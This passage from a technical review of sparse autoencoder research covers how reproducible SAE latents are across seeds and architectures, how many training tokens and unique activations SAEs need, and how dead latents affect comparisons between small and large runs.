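Pairing A1 with B1, A2 with B3 and A3 with B2 gives a total similarity of 2.35, the highest of the six possible pairings. A2 is more similar to B2 than A3 is, but pairing A2 with B2 would leave A3 with B3 and lower the total to 2.15. With a similarity threshold of 0.7, only A1 and A3 have counterparts in the other run.

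Nearest-neighbour matching, as in SAE stitching, lets several latents share a counterpart. In the example, all three latents would have one, because A2 and A3 could both be matched to B2.

Most comparisons use decoder directions. Bussmann and Leask explain that these determine a latent's effect on the model, while encoder directions also have to limit interference from other features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, use a stricter test. They match encoder and decoder directions separately, and count a latent as shared only if both matchings pair it with the same latent at a similarity of at least 0.7. Suppose the table shows decoder similarities, and the encoder directions also pair A1 with B1, at 0.85, but pair A3 with B3. Then only A1 is shared, and the overlap is one third.

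### From over 90% to 30%

*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) compared ReLU SAEs trained with an L1 penalty from different seeds on GPT-2 small. Two SAEs trained to reconstruct activations learned similar latents, while two trained only to preserve the model's final predictions learned quite different ones. When the second kind were also trained to reproduce the activations of later layers, their latents were similar again. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* compared SAEs of equal width, also on GPT-2, and found that 94% of latents had a close match.

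Paulo and Belrose, of the research group EleutherAI, found much less overlap in TopK SAEs. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents on the output of the sixth MLP block of Pythia-160M, using 8 billion tokens, and only 42% of the latents were shared. Their lowest figure was 30%, for two SAEs with 131,072 latents on an MLP block of Llama 3 8B, the largest model they studied. An EleutherAI blog post gives about 53% for another pair of TopK SAEs.

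Paulo and Belrose got essentially the same share with nearest neighbours as with one-to-one matching, so the matching method doesn't explain the drop. Both of their Pythia runs used the same data in the same order, so only the initial weights differed. A group repeating someone else's experiment would normally shuffle the data differently too, which could reduce the overlap further.

Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia-160M with different seeds, and about 35% of an SAE's latents had no match in any of the other eight. This share fell slowly as seeds were added. The curve that best fitted the decline levelled off above zero, though nine seeds can't show what would happen with hundreds.

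Many unshared latents looked interpretable. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 in automated scoring. The latent it was paired with in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10 and seemed to fire on fragments of longer words. Shared latents scored higher on average, but a latent with a good description may still not reappear in another run. A single run therefore misses some interpretable latents that another run of the same size would have found.

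### Width or architecture?

The high early figures came from ReLU SAEs and the low later ones from TopK SAEs, which Paulo and Belrose describe as wider. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, compared architectures at a fixed width of 16,384, on layer 7 of GPT-2. For each latent in one run, they estimated a reappearance rate:

$$\hat p = \frac{\text{other runs with a matching latent}}{\text{number of other runs}}$$

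Here, two latents from different runs match if their decoder similarity is at least 0.7. A latent is stable if it has a match in at least 95% of the other runs, and unstable if it has a match in at most 5%.

| Architecture | L0 | Explained variance | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| ReLU with L1 | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
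| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

Architecture clearly affects stability by itself. At an L0 of about 60, 81% of the ReLU latents were stable, compared with 52% of the TopK latents. The ReLU SAEs reconstructed the activations less well, but this accounts for only part of the difference. When a ReLU SAE and a TopK SAE each explained about 86% of the variance, 76% of the ReLU latents and 62% of the TopK latents were stable. JumpReLU SAEs had fewer unstable latents than TopK SAEs with equally good reconstruction. BatchTopK gave almost the same results as TopK, so the instability doesn't depend on whether the limit on active latents applies to one token or a whole batch.

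The table also shows that a larger $k$ made TopK latents less stable. Paulo and Belrose saw the same trend on Pythia-160M.

Width has its own effect, but it is harder to isolate. In Paulo and Belrose's experiments on Pythia-160M, overlap fell as the TopK SAEs got wider. But every SAE was trained on 8 billion tokens, so the wider ones had fewer tokens per latent. Overlap rose with longer training, so part of the apparent width effect may be undertraining. (*How many training tokens are enough?* compares short and long runs directly.) Longer training doesn't eliminate instability, though. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on up to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share levelled off at about 8%.

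The change from ReLU to TopK is more likely than width to explain the gap between the early GPT-2 results and the Pythia result, although the subject model and the place of attachment changed too. Width probably isn't the main reason because about 26,000 of the 46,080 latents stayed alive in the SAE that Braun and colleagues analysed at layer 6, which is close to the 32,768 in the Pythia SAEs. The Llama 3 8B SAE had lower overlap than SAEs with the same expansion factor on smaller models, but it also had more latents, so the evidence doesn't separate the effect of width from that of the subject model.

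### What the unstable latents do

Gerasimov and colleagues studied unstable latents using 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, each with $k=64$ and trained on 1 billion tokens. The average reappearance rate was about 75%, far higher than the overlap on Pythia or Llama.

On average, unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens and stable ones on 0.44%. Multiplying these rates by the number of latents in each group gives an estimate of about 3 unstable latents and 38 stable ones active on a typical token. Latents with intermediate reappearance rates, which make up 38% of the dictionary, account for the other 23 or so.

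To measure how much the latents contribute, the researchers switched off random groups of them. They removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones to compensate for the difference in firing rate. By the averages above, this made the unstable group more active overall than the stable group. Yet removing the unstable group barely changed the explained variance and had only a modest effect on GPT-2's predictions, while removing the stable group did much more damage. The test didn't cover the intermediate latents, so it shows only that the least reproducible tenth of the dictionary matters little to reconstruction.

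Unstable latents mostly fired on spelling fragments, punctuation and capital letters, while many stable ones represented grammatical constructions or groups of related meanings. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the automatic descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of those of stable ones. The word "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively. GPT-5 predicted with 88% accuracy whether a latent was stable from its description alone.

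A researcher with enough compute for several runs can select the reproducible latents. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates and initialised a new SAE with those most likely to reappear. After brief training, its explained variance was close to that of an ordinary SAE. But further training made some of these latents less reproducible, which suggests that the less reproducible directions help reconstruction a little.

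### Different latents in the same subspace

Two runs can learn groups of latents that cover the same part of activation space, even if no latent in one group matches a latent in the other. For example, any two directions in a plane that aren't parallel can serve as its axes, so two SAEs could learn different axes and still describe the same points.

Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. The decoder directions of unstable latents were concentrated in fewer dimensions than those of stable latents. The main dimensions for unstable latents in one run also captured the unstable latents of other runs almost as well as those runs' own main dimensions did. A simple classifier trained on one run to recognise unstable latents by their decoder directions worked nearly as well on another.

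To check that a shared subspace could produce such instability, the researchers built artificial activations in 32 dimensions from 100 features. The first 80 features had unrelated directions. The other 20 all lay in a single plane:

$$W = \begin{bmatrix} D \\ UV \end{bmatrix}$$

$D$ holds the 80 unrelated directions. The two rows of $V$ span the plane, and each row of $U$ gives the position of one of the 20 features in it. Each activation was the sum of eight features. Any combination of the 20 features adds up to a point in the plane, which two numbers describe. Many different sets of latents can reconstruct such points, and the original 20 features have little advantage in training loss.

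SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the 80 unrelated features almost perfectly every time. Latents for the 20 features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the subspace they covered was more similar between runs than expected by chance. The result also fits Michaud and colleagues' account of feature manifolds, in which an SAE covers a circle with latents for short arcs whose starting points are arbitrary.

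The researchers then repeated the GPT-2 experiment on a copy of the model with random weights, which had learned nothing. Almost no latents were stable over a wide range of similarity thresholds, whereas the trained model kept a large stable group. Automated interpretability didn't reveal the difference, because latents from the random model could also score well. (*Do methods that win in small runs win in large ones?* covers other tests against random baselines.)

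### Sets of active latents

Researchers sometimes compare the whole set of latents active on a word instead of individual latents. These sets have a separate instability, which appears within a single trained SAE. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) tested how the set changes when an adjective is added to a noun. If each latent stood for one property, "yellow shovel" should keep the latents for "shovel" and add some for "yellow".

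The test used 200 sequences, each adding up to five adjectives to a noun, and recorded which latents were active on the noun itself. The main results come from an SAE with about 16,000 latents on Gemma 3 270M. Typically between 20% and 60% of the noun's original latents stopped firing, and more stopped with each added adjective. Other models and SAE designs showed broadly the same pattern. A TopK SAE could never pass the test exactly, because a new latent can fire only if another stops.

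Absorption could explain some of the loss, but Bolik and colleagues saw similar losses in Matryoshka SAEs, which should be less prone to it. In the middle layers, about 60% of the lost latents had been active earlier in the network. On the noun, most of these had fallen to a value near their firing threshold instead of becoming strongly negative. A simple count of active latents can therefore exaggerate how much the representation has changed. Anyone comparing sets of active latents between seeds would have to separate this sensitivity to wording from the effect of the seed.

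### Replacing the encoder with sparse coding

An ordinary SAE calculates all its latents in one pass through the encoder. Sparse coding instead searches for the best combination of latents for each activation separately. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, used this approach to make dictionaries more consistent between seeds. Their method, ConSDL, repeats three steps:

1. With the decoder fixed, it searches for a sparse set of non-negative strengths that reconstructs the activation.
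2. It keeps the chosen latents but adjusts their strengths without the sparsity penalty, which would otherwise make them too small.
3. It updates the decoder, with a penalty on latents that fire together and have very similar directions.

Choi and colleagues compared ConSDL with six SAE designs on GPT-2 small, using 500 million tokens, three seeds and widths from 3,072 to 12,288. They matched latents one-to-one, then measured the average similarity of the matched latents' decoder directions and the average correlation between their activations. The table gives averages over nine combinations of width and L0.

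| Method | Similarity of directions | Correlation of activations |
|---|---|---|
| ConSDL | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| TopK SAE | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| MP-SAE, which selects latents one at a time | 0.86 | 0.56 |

These are averages over all latents, so they aren't comparable with the percentages of shared latents above. On GPT-2, ConSDL's advantage over the best SAE on each measure is fairly small, at 2.3% for directions and 9.6% for activations. Its latents were also no better than TopK latents at detecting concepts in text.

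Near-duplicate latents can make a dictionary look more consistent than it is. When Choi and colleagues left out ConSDL's penalty on similar latents, the direction score on Pythia-160M was 0.84, but it fell to 0.79 after they removed duplicates. ReLU SAEs also had many duplicates, but their direction score averaged only 0.74 across the study's two language models and two vision models, compared with 0.73 for TopK. So the large advantage of ReLU SAEs in Gerasimov and colleagues' experiment may not carry over to other models and measures.

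For the widest dictionaries on Pythia-160M, training ConSDL took about ten times as long per token as training a TopK SAE, not counting time spent running the subject model. For the same SAE training time, a researcher could train about ten TopK SAEs with different seeds and see which latents recur. Choi and colleagues haven't shown that the method works on language models with billions of parameters or with much larger dictionaries.

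### Unreal features or an undetermined basis?

Unstable latents in GPT-2 occupy subspaces that recur across runs. This is good evidence that many of these latents reflect something in the activations, since we wouldn't expect noise to occupy the same subspaces each time. The individual directions may still be arbitrary. If so, a researcher could reasonably say that GPT-2 represents some information in the subspace, but not that it has a separate feature for each latent found there. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that this mechanism explains every unstable latent.

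Separate SAE runs can also learn different features even when the data determines the correct ones. Choi and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on artificial activations with 768 dimensions, built from features with unrelated directions. With 3,072 equally common features, the learned directions had an average similarity of 0.98 to the true ones. With 12,288 features, the average fell to 0.18. ConSDL still recovered those features almost perfectly, so the fault lay in the TopK training and not in the data. Some of the instability on real language models could have the same cause, in which case better training would reduce it. Nobody has established how much comes from failed training and how much from an arbitrary choice of axes.

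Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way of dividing up activation space, not a complete list of the features a model uses. This seems right for TopK SAEs. A single run doesn't justify treating any latent as a basic unit of the model, especially if the latent fires rarely or responds to a fragment of spelling. As with width, variation between seeds is less of a problem for positive findings, because a latent's effect on the model's answers doesn't depend on whether it would appear with another seed.

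Features that recur across runs can still be wrong, because some errors are the same in every run. Hedging, for example, could mix the same correlated features into a latent with every seed, and a researcher would count that latent as stable. Still, in Choi and colleagues' artificial data, runs that agreed with one another usually came closer to the true directions, with a correlation of 0.90.

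## How many training tokens are enough?

An SAE that stops training early may learn different latents from one that trains longer, just as two SAEs with different seeds do. Two studies from 2026 suggest that the number of tokens an SAE needs depends on what researchers want from it. A few tens of millions of activations can be enough for good reconstruction. Individual latents need far more data to resemble those from a long run, and nobody has found the point at which they stop changing.

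### Training tokens and unique activations

A run of 1 billion training tokens can show the SAE a billion different activations once each, or 10 million activations 100 times. The SAE gets the same amount of training either way, but repeated activations can't teach it a feature that none of them contains. If a feature occurs on each token with probability $p$, and tokens are independent, the chance that $U$ unique activations include no example of it is

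$$(1-p)^U$$

If a feature occurs once in 10 million tokens, a store of 10 million activations has a 37% chance of containing no examples of it, and training on the store repeatedly doesn't change that. If the store does include the feature, it probably has only one or two examples. An SAE trained on the same sentence 100 times might learn something about that sentence instead of the general feature. A store of 160 million activations would have 16 examples on average.

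Real tokens aren't independent. A rare name often appears several times in one document and in no others, so a store is more likely to miss it than the formula predicts. Koriagin and colleagues use the formula only to motivate their experiments, not to calculate how much data an SAE needs.

### Replaying stored activations

Researchers who store activations can train on the same ones several times. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, a mild example, most of the SAEs come from the second pass over 500 million tokens.

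Koriagin and colleagues replayed activations up to 128 times. They trained BatchTopK SAEs with $k=32$ on layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, at four widths and three training-token budgets. For each combination, they tried eight sizes of activation store, from 1/128 of the budget to the whole budget. Training length stayed the same within each set of eight, so only the number of unique activations changed. They measured explained variance on a million tokens that no SAE had trained on.

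SAEs trained on very small stores of activations did badly. With 128 million training tokens, an SAE with 16,000 latents explained 58.0% of the variance when it was trained on 1 million activations 128 times each, and 63.9% when every activation was new. Explained variance rose quickly as the store grew, then levelled off. The table shows the best explained variance for each width and budget, with the smallest store that came within 0.005 of it in brackets.

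| Width | 128 million training tokens | 640 million | 1.28 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 0.639 (8 million) | 0.652 (20 million) | 0.653 (20 million) |
| 32,000 | 0.661 (16 million) | 0.680 (40 million) | 0.681 (40 million) |
| 64,000 | 0.665 (16 million) | 0.700 (80 million) | 0.703 (80 million) |
| 128,000 | 0.673 (16 million) | 0.711 (80 million) | 0.720 (160 million) |

At the largest budget, doubling an SAE's width doubled the number of unique activations it needed, which was about 1,250 per latent. This figure is rough because each store of activations tested was twice the size of the previous one.

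The frequency rule from Claude 3 Sonnet suggests a possible reason. Under that rule, the threshold for learning a concept is one occurrence per $n$ tokens for an SAE with $n$ alive latents. A store with 1,250 activations per latent therefore contains about 1,250 examples of a concept at the threshold. A wider SAE can learn rarer concepts, so its store must be larger to contain the same number of examples. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

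For the narrowest SAE at the largest budget, replay cut disk storage from 9.54 TiB to 153 GiB, a 64-fold reduction. The widest SAE still needed 1.19 TiB, an eightfold reduction. Reductions for the other combinations fell between these two.

Replaying activations saves the most storage when an SAE trains on many tokens per latent, so the saving would probably be small for the largest SAEs. Gao and colleagues trained their largest SAE on only about 2,500 tokens per latent. If SAEs of that width also need 1,250 unique activations per latent, replay would only halve the storage.

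Replay can save compute too, because the subject model processes each piece of text only once. By the operation counts in *What does a run cost, and which resource runs out first?*, 64 passes over the smaller store would cut the total arithmetic for the narrowest SAE by a factor of more than nine. For the widest SAE, eight passes would roughly halve the total, since training the SAE accounts for a much larger share of it. Koriagin and colleagues didn't measure running times.

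The recommended store size also depends on how much quality loss a researcher will accept. At 640 million training tokens, halving the tolerance from 0.005 to 0.0025 doubled the required size for three of the four widths.

Explained variance levelled off in the same way at an early and a late layer of Llama, in three Qwen3 models, and with TopK and JumpReLU SAEs. It also levelled off on mathematical text and Python code. With 32,000 latents and 640 million training tokens, an SAE needed 80 million unique activations for mathematics and 40 million for both Python and ordinary web text. The pattern therefore seems robust, but a researcher working with specialised text can't assume that the web-text numbers apply.

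### The law for repeated data

Koriagin and colleagues adapted a formula for language models trained on repeated text. It converts repeated activations into an equivalent number of fresh ones. If a run shows $U$ unique activations for a total of $N$ training tokens, each activation is repeated $R = N/U - 1$ times after its first showing. The effective number of activations is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = U\left[1 + R^*\left(1 - e^{-R/R^*}\right)\right]$$

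The first use of an activation counts in full, and each repeat counts for less than the one before. $R^*$ sets how quickly the value of repeats declines. When $R$ is much smaller than $R^*$, repeats are almost as useful as fresh activations. When $R$ is much larger, further repeats add almost nothing, and $N_{\text{eff}}$ approaches a maximum of $U(1+R^*)$.

The effective number then goes into a formula for explained variance (EV):

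$$\text{EV} = 0.760 - 0.328\,n^{-0.486} - 0.440\,N_{\text{eff}}^{-0.477}, \qquad R^* = 103.3\,n^{-0.526}$$

The published coefficients match the measurements when the width $n$ is in thousands and $N_{\text{eff}}$ is in millions. The constant 0.760 is the estimated ceiling, the second term is the loss from having too few latents, and the third is the loss from having too little data. The ceiling applies only to this layer and sparsity. A JumpReLU SAE on the same layer reached 0.763 with 32,000 latents, but with about 100 active per token instead of 32.

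$R^*$ falls from about 24 for an SAE with 16,000 latents to about 8 for one with 128,000, so wide SAEs benefit less from repeats. According to the law, 64 passes over 20 million activations (1.28 billion training tokens) are worth about 466 million fresh activations to the narrower SAE but only about 181 million to the wider one.

The researchers tested the law on results they had left out of the fit. When they fitted it to the smallest and largest budgets, it predicted explained variance at the middle budget with a typical error of 0.003. When they fitted it to the three narrower widths, it predicted the widest SAE well at 1.28 billion training tokens but less well at smaller budgets, where that SAE had trained too little.

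They also tested whether the curve had the same shape at other layers and in other models. It did, with errors below 0.001, but only after they refitted the parameters that set its level. This was an easier test. It also can't show whether width has the same effect elsewhere, because all the curves came from SAEs with 32,000 latents.

The law is useful for choosing which store size to try first, but it isn't precise enough to replace a test. Its typical error on the main results was 0.0048, almost as large as the 0.005 tolerance that defines the required store. For six of the twelve combinations of width and budget, the law gave the same store size as the measurements, and for the other six it gave one twice as large. Overestimating is fairly safe, but the law could underestimate on a new model. The main results also come from one run per setting, so some of the differences may be due to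 chance.

### What short runs hide about width

A short run can make a wide SAE look much less useful than it is. With 128 million training tokens, the SAE with 128,000 latents explained only 0.034 more of the variance than the one with 16,000. With 1.28 billion tokens, it explained 0.067 more. The short run is even more misleading when comparing 32,000 latents with 64,000. Doubling the width added less than 0.004 at the smallest budget, so a researcher might reasonably have decided that the extra latents weren't worth adding. At the largest budget, it added 0.022.

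At 128 million tokens, the widest SAE had only about 1,000 training tokens per latent, while the narrowest had 8,000. The widest was still improving at the end of the experiment, gaining 0.009 when its budget rose from 640 million to 1.28 billion tokens, compared with less than 0.001 for the narrowest. More training would probably have increased the widest SAE's advantage.

The law for repeated data doesn't capture this effect because it adds separate width and data terms. With fresh activations, it predicts that the widest SAE will have the same advantage, 0.054, at every budget, which is too high for the short runs and too low for the long ones.

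In an earlier ICML 2026 abstract, Koriagin and colleagues wrote that quality depends mainly on the number of unique activations. Their results suggest that this is too strong for wide SAEs. With 128,000 latents, one pass over 128 million activations gave an explained variance of at most 0.673, while eight passes over 80 million gave at least 0.706. The second SAE did better because it trained for five times as long, even though it saw less text.

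### Good reconstruction from 5 million tokens

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* looked at individual latents as well as reconstruction. The researchers trained ReLU, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, Pythia-160M and Qwen3-8B, with widths of 16,384 and 65,536 (only 65,536 for Qwen). They compared budgets of 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference run of 500 million. They created the smaller budgets by keeping 1%, 5% or 10% of the activations from each batch of new text.

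Reconstruction was close to the reference early on. For a BatchTopK SAE with 16,384 latents and $k=80$ on Gemma 2 2B, loss recovered was 0.979 at 5 million tokens, 0.985 at 50 million and 0.987 at 500 million.

Loss recovered understates the gap because of its zero baseline. The 5-million-token SAE left 2.1% of the loss unrecovered, about 60% more than the reference's 1.3%. Explained variance is more sensitive. In the Llama experiments, it differed clearly between token budgets that were all larger than 5 million.

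Many of the ReLU SAEs are also unlike the ones researchers normally use. Only three of the twelve ReLU reference SAEs on Gemma 2 2B have between 20 and 200 active latents per token, the range Karvonen and colleagues recommend. The one with 16,384 latents and the weakest penalty has about 1,290. On Pythia-160M, whose activations have only 768 dimensions, one SAE has almost 2,000. Good reconstruction is easy with so many active latents, so these SAEs provide little evidence about how much data a sparse one needs.

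Even a fixed $k$ didn't always keep sparsity the same. On Pythia-160M, a BatchTopK SAE with 65,536 latents and a target $k$ of 80 had an L0 at evaluation of 352 after 5 million training tokens and 268 after 500 million. The short run used more latents per token and still reconstructed slightly worse.

### Did the short runs take fewer steps?

The paper doesn't make clear whether the SAEs trained on less data also trained for fewer steps, which we need to know to interpret the results. It reports a batch size of 2,048, the same number of steps at every budget, and only one use of each selected activation. These three statements can't all be true, because at that batch size a single pass takes about 244,000 steps over 500 million activations but only about 2,400 over 5 million.

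The number of active latents indicates that the sparsity warm-up almost certainly finished in the 5-million-token run. The paper gives a warm-up of 5,000 steps, during which the penalty on active latents rises to its full value, so a run of 2,400 steps would have stopped with the penalty at about half that value. For the ReLU SAE with 16,384 latents and the strongest penalty (0.06) on Gemma, half would be about 0.03. Another SAE in the study, trained with a penalty of 0.03, had 271 active latents in its 500-million-token run. The 5-million-token SAE had only 83.4, almost the same as its own reference, which had 84.0.

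This could have happened in at least two ways. The short runs might have taken many more than 2,400 steps, either by repeating activations or by using much smaller batches. The experiment would then mainly measure the effect of having fewer unique activations. Or the short runs might have used a shorter warm-up. The experiment would then also reflect the effect of less training, so a longer run on the same 5 million activations might have done better.

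The same settings cause less trouble when training on more tokens. *Aligned Training* (2026), which proposes a way to make SAE features more stable, also uses batches of 2,048 and a 5,000-step warm-up, but trains on 50 million tokens. The warm-up therefore takes about a fifth of the run's roughly 24,000 steps. Each run takes about 13 minutes on an H100 GPU, which helps explain why researchers like short runs.

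### Scores that don't improve with data

More data doesn't improve every measure of an SAE. Absorption, for example, often gets worse. The table compares SAEs with 65,536 latents on Gemma 2 2B. The BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs have about 80 active latents, and the ReLU SAE has about 100. Lower is better for absorption and higher is better for spurious correlation removal.

| Architecture | Absorption, 5 million tokens | Absorption, 500 million | Spurious correlation removal, 5 million | Spurious correlation removal, 500 million |
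|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| BatchTopK | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| JumpReLU | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| Matryoshka | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.43 |

Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier that has learned to rely on something irrelevant, such as a person's gender when identifying their profession. The researcher switches off the latents most closely related to gender and checks whether the classifier identifies professions more accurately. This should work well if the SAE represents gender in a small group of separate latents.

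Koriagin and colleagues also found that absorption rose with the number of unique activations, for SAEs with 32,000 and 64,000 latents. Their runs all had the same length, so longer training can't be the only cause. One possible explanation is that SAEs trained on less data have learned fewer of the specific latents that take over from general ones. But in the BatchTopK SAE on Gemma with 65,536 latents and $k=160$, absorption was slightly lower at 500 million tokens than at 5 million.

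A low absorption score from a short run is therefore weak evidence that a method prevents absorption. At 5 million tokens, the BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs in the table look almost equally good. At 500 million, absorption is more than ten times higher in the BatchTopK SAE than in the Matryoshka SAE. Each result comes from a single run, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, because it is large and Matryoshka training was designed to prevent absorption.

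Other scores hardly depended on the amount of data. Sparse probing scores, which measure how well one latent can detect a known concept such as the sentiment of a review, changed little in either study. Automated interpretability scores improved slightly with more data. On Gemma, the average score for BatchTopK SAEs was 0.032 higher at 500 million tokens than at 5 million, but only 0.003 higher than at 50 million. A researcher who looked only at these two scores might conclude that a very short run was enough.

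*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* reports statistical tests of these differences, but for BatchTopK on Gemma, each test compares only four pairs of SAEs, with one run of each. Such a test can easily miss a real difference, so a non-significant result doesn't show that the short run was as good as the long one.

The researchers also tried choosing activations that were as different from one another as possible. This gave higher interpretability scores than random selection in 79% of comparisons, but reconstruction was worse. The method favoured unusually large activations. In the 5-million-token selection for Gemma, the average size was 29% above normal.

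This selection also changed the sparsity of the SAEs, which may explain some of the benefit. With 16,384 latents, $k=80$ and 5 million tokens on Gemma, the BatchTopK SAE had about 51 active latents after this selection and 80 after random selection. SAEs with fewer active latents generally had higher interpretability scores in the study. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a more varied set of activations makes latents easier to understand.

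### Are they the same latents?

Extra data had its clearest effect on the latents. The researchers compared each smaller run with the 500-million-token reference, using Paulo and Belrose's strict test with its similarity threshold of 0.7.

| Subject model | Architecture | Shared at 5 million tokens | At 25 million | At 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | BatchTopK | 2% | 17% | 29% |
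| Gemma 2 2B | ReLU | 28% | 41% | 47% |
| Qwen3-8B | BatchTopK | 1% | 9% | 18% |
| Qwen3-8B | ReLU | 19% | 25% | 30% |
| Pythia-160M | BatchTopK | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| Pythia-160M | ReLU | 24% | 29% | 32% |

The BatchTopK result for Gemma suggests that reconstruction is a poor guide to individual latents. At 5 million tokens, the SAE recovered almost as much of the loss as the reference, but only one in fifty of its latents was shared. The percentages depend on the similarity threshold. At 50 million tokens, 18% of the BatchTopK latents on Qwen3-8B were shared with a threshold of 0.7, and 49% with a threshold of 0.5. The share rose with the amount of data at both thresholds.

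The paper also reports a weaker measure, which requires the encoder and decoder to match the same reference latent but sets no minimum similarity. By this measure, 67% of the BatchTopK latents on Gemma had a counterpart at 5 million tokens, and 83% did at 50 million. The researchers conclude that the short runs had begun to learn recognisable versions of the reference latents.

Some of these counterparts may match simply because the two SAEs probably started from the same weights. In two of the paper's three example pairs, the matched latents have the same index number in both SAEs, which would be very unlikely if the runs had started from different random weights. Two latents that began in the same place could match even if they went on to learn different things.

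One of the examples looks like such a case. Latent 2782 in the short run fired on the word "average" and statistical expressions, while latent 2782 in the reference fired on mathematical formatting and LaTeX code. Their average similarity was below 0.2, but two unrelated directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. A slight resemblance left over from the start of training could therefore be enough to pair them.

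### Would another 500-million-token run match any better?

The study has no second reference run, so we don't know the highest match a smaller run could reach. The 29% for Gemma shouldn't be compared with 100%, since even Paulo and Belrose's two long runs on Pythia-160M shared only 42% of their latents. If two 500-million-token runs on Gemma shared 40%, the 50-million-token run would have reached nearly three-quarters of the possible match, but only about a third if they shared 90%.

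Paulo and Belrose's result isn't a direct estimate of the limit because their SAEs had different initial weights. The SAEs in the data study probably all started from the same weights, which should make them more alike. A direct estimate would need another 500-million-token run with the same initial weights and a different sample of text. A further run with different initial weights would show how much of the match comes from sharing them.

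The paper offers a mathematical argument that a run on a random fraction of the data should eventually learn the same latents as a run on all of it. The proof makes four assumptions:

- Both runs have the same training objective.
- The loss on each sample approaches the loss on all possible activations as the sample grows.
- Training finds the best solution for its data.
- There is only one best set of latents, apart from their order.

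The experiments with different seeds give good reason to doubt that real SAEs meet both of the last two conditions, because the seed wouldn't matter if training always found the single best set of latents. The proof also describes what happens as the amount of data grows without limit, so we can't use it to determine whether 50 million or 500 million tokens is enough.

### Why reconstruction settles first

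Reconstruction can stop improving while many latents are still changing, because some latents contribute less to it than others. In GPT-2, switching off the latents that rarely reappeared across seeds barely changed explained variance. Two SAEs could therefore differ in many such latents and still reconstruct activations almost equally well. Explained variance also gives little weight to a rare feature, since even a perfect latent for it would improve reconstruction on only a few tokens.

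Koriagin and colleagues showed that an SAE trained by replaying a small store of activations can reconstruct activations nearly as well as one trained on fresh text, but they didn't test whether the two learn the same latents. If the store has only a few examples of a rare feature, the SAE's latent for that feature could depend heavily on which examples those are.

For a study of reconstruction with 32,000 latents, 40 million activations replayed many times seem a sensible starting point. For a claim about a particular latent, the evidence doesn't support any fixed number of tokens. The share of matching BatchTopK latents was still rising quickly between 25 and 50 million tokens, and the study didn't test any token counts between 50 and 500 million. Even very long training may not be enough for some latents, as the 10-billion-token runs on GPT-2 showed.

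## Do methods that win in small runs win in large ones?

Researchers use small runs to choose training settings and compare SAE designs before starting a large run. Wider SAEs often need different settings. Rankings of designs seem more stable, since in two well-documented comparisons the design that won in narrow SAEs won by a larger margin in wider ones. But several common tests can't reliably distinguish similar SAEs, so many published rankings are uncertain at any width.

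### Dead latents

A small run can hide the problem of dead latents. In the SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, the share of dead latents rose from about 2% in the narrowest to 65% in the widest. A method for preventing dead latents would have looked almost worthless in a test on the narrowest SAE, even though it could have rescued nearly two thirds of the latents in the widest.

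A dead latent tends to stay dead because training on reconstruction error only adjusts latents that fire. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of latents died in Gao and colleagues' tests, which made reconstruction substantially worse. With two countermeasures, 7% of latents were dead in their largest SAE.

One method is to initialise the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, so that each latent's encoder and decoder directions start out the same. A latent then fires on activations that point in its direction, and its contribution reduces the reconstruction error from the start. If the directions were unrelated, a latent would at first add an irrelevant vector whenever it fired, and training might stop it from firing.

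The other countermeasure is an auxiliary loss, which gives dead latents something to learn from:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}} = \lVert (x-\hat{x}) - W_{\text{dec}}\,z_{\text{dead}} \rVert_2^2$$

Here $x-\hat{x}$ is the ordinary reconstruction error, and $z_{\text{dead}}$ contains the dead latents that came closest to firing. Training moves these latents towards whatever the working latents fail to reconstruct.

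A method of preventing dead latents that works for one SAE design may be inadequate for another. The SAEs in *SynthSAEBench* had only 4,096 latents, but the Matryoshka SAEs still had many dead ones at low L0. The standard auxiliary loss trains every dead latent on the error of the full SAE, but a latent in the smallest nested dictionary has to reduce that dictionary's error, which is much larger than the full SAE's. A separate auxiliary loss for each nested dictionary reduced the number of dead latents but didn't eliminate them.

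Dead latents can also reverse a ranking. In the first version of SAEBench, which Karvonen and colleagues released in December 2024, ReLU SAEs seemed to have less feature absorption than other designs. When the researchers adopted a better training procedure for ReLU SAEs, these had the most. The researchers believe the earlier result came from a high share of dead latents. An SAE with few working latents presumably has fewer specific latents to take over from the general ones.

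The training procedure, not the SAE's width, caused the reversal. But dead latents become more common as SAEs get wider, so widening an SAE without changing the procedure could produce the same kind of error.

### Learning rate

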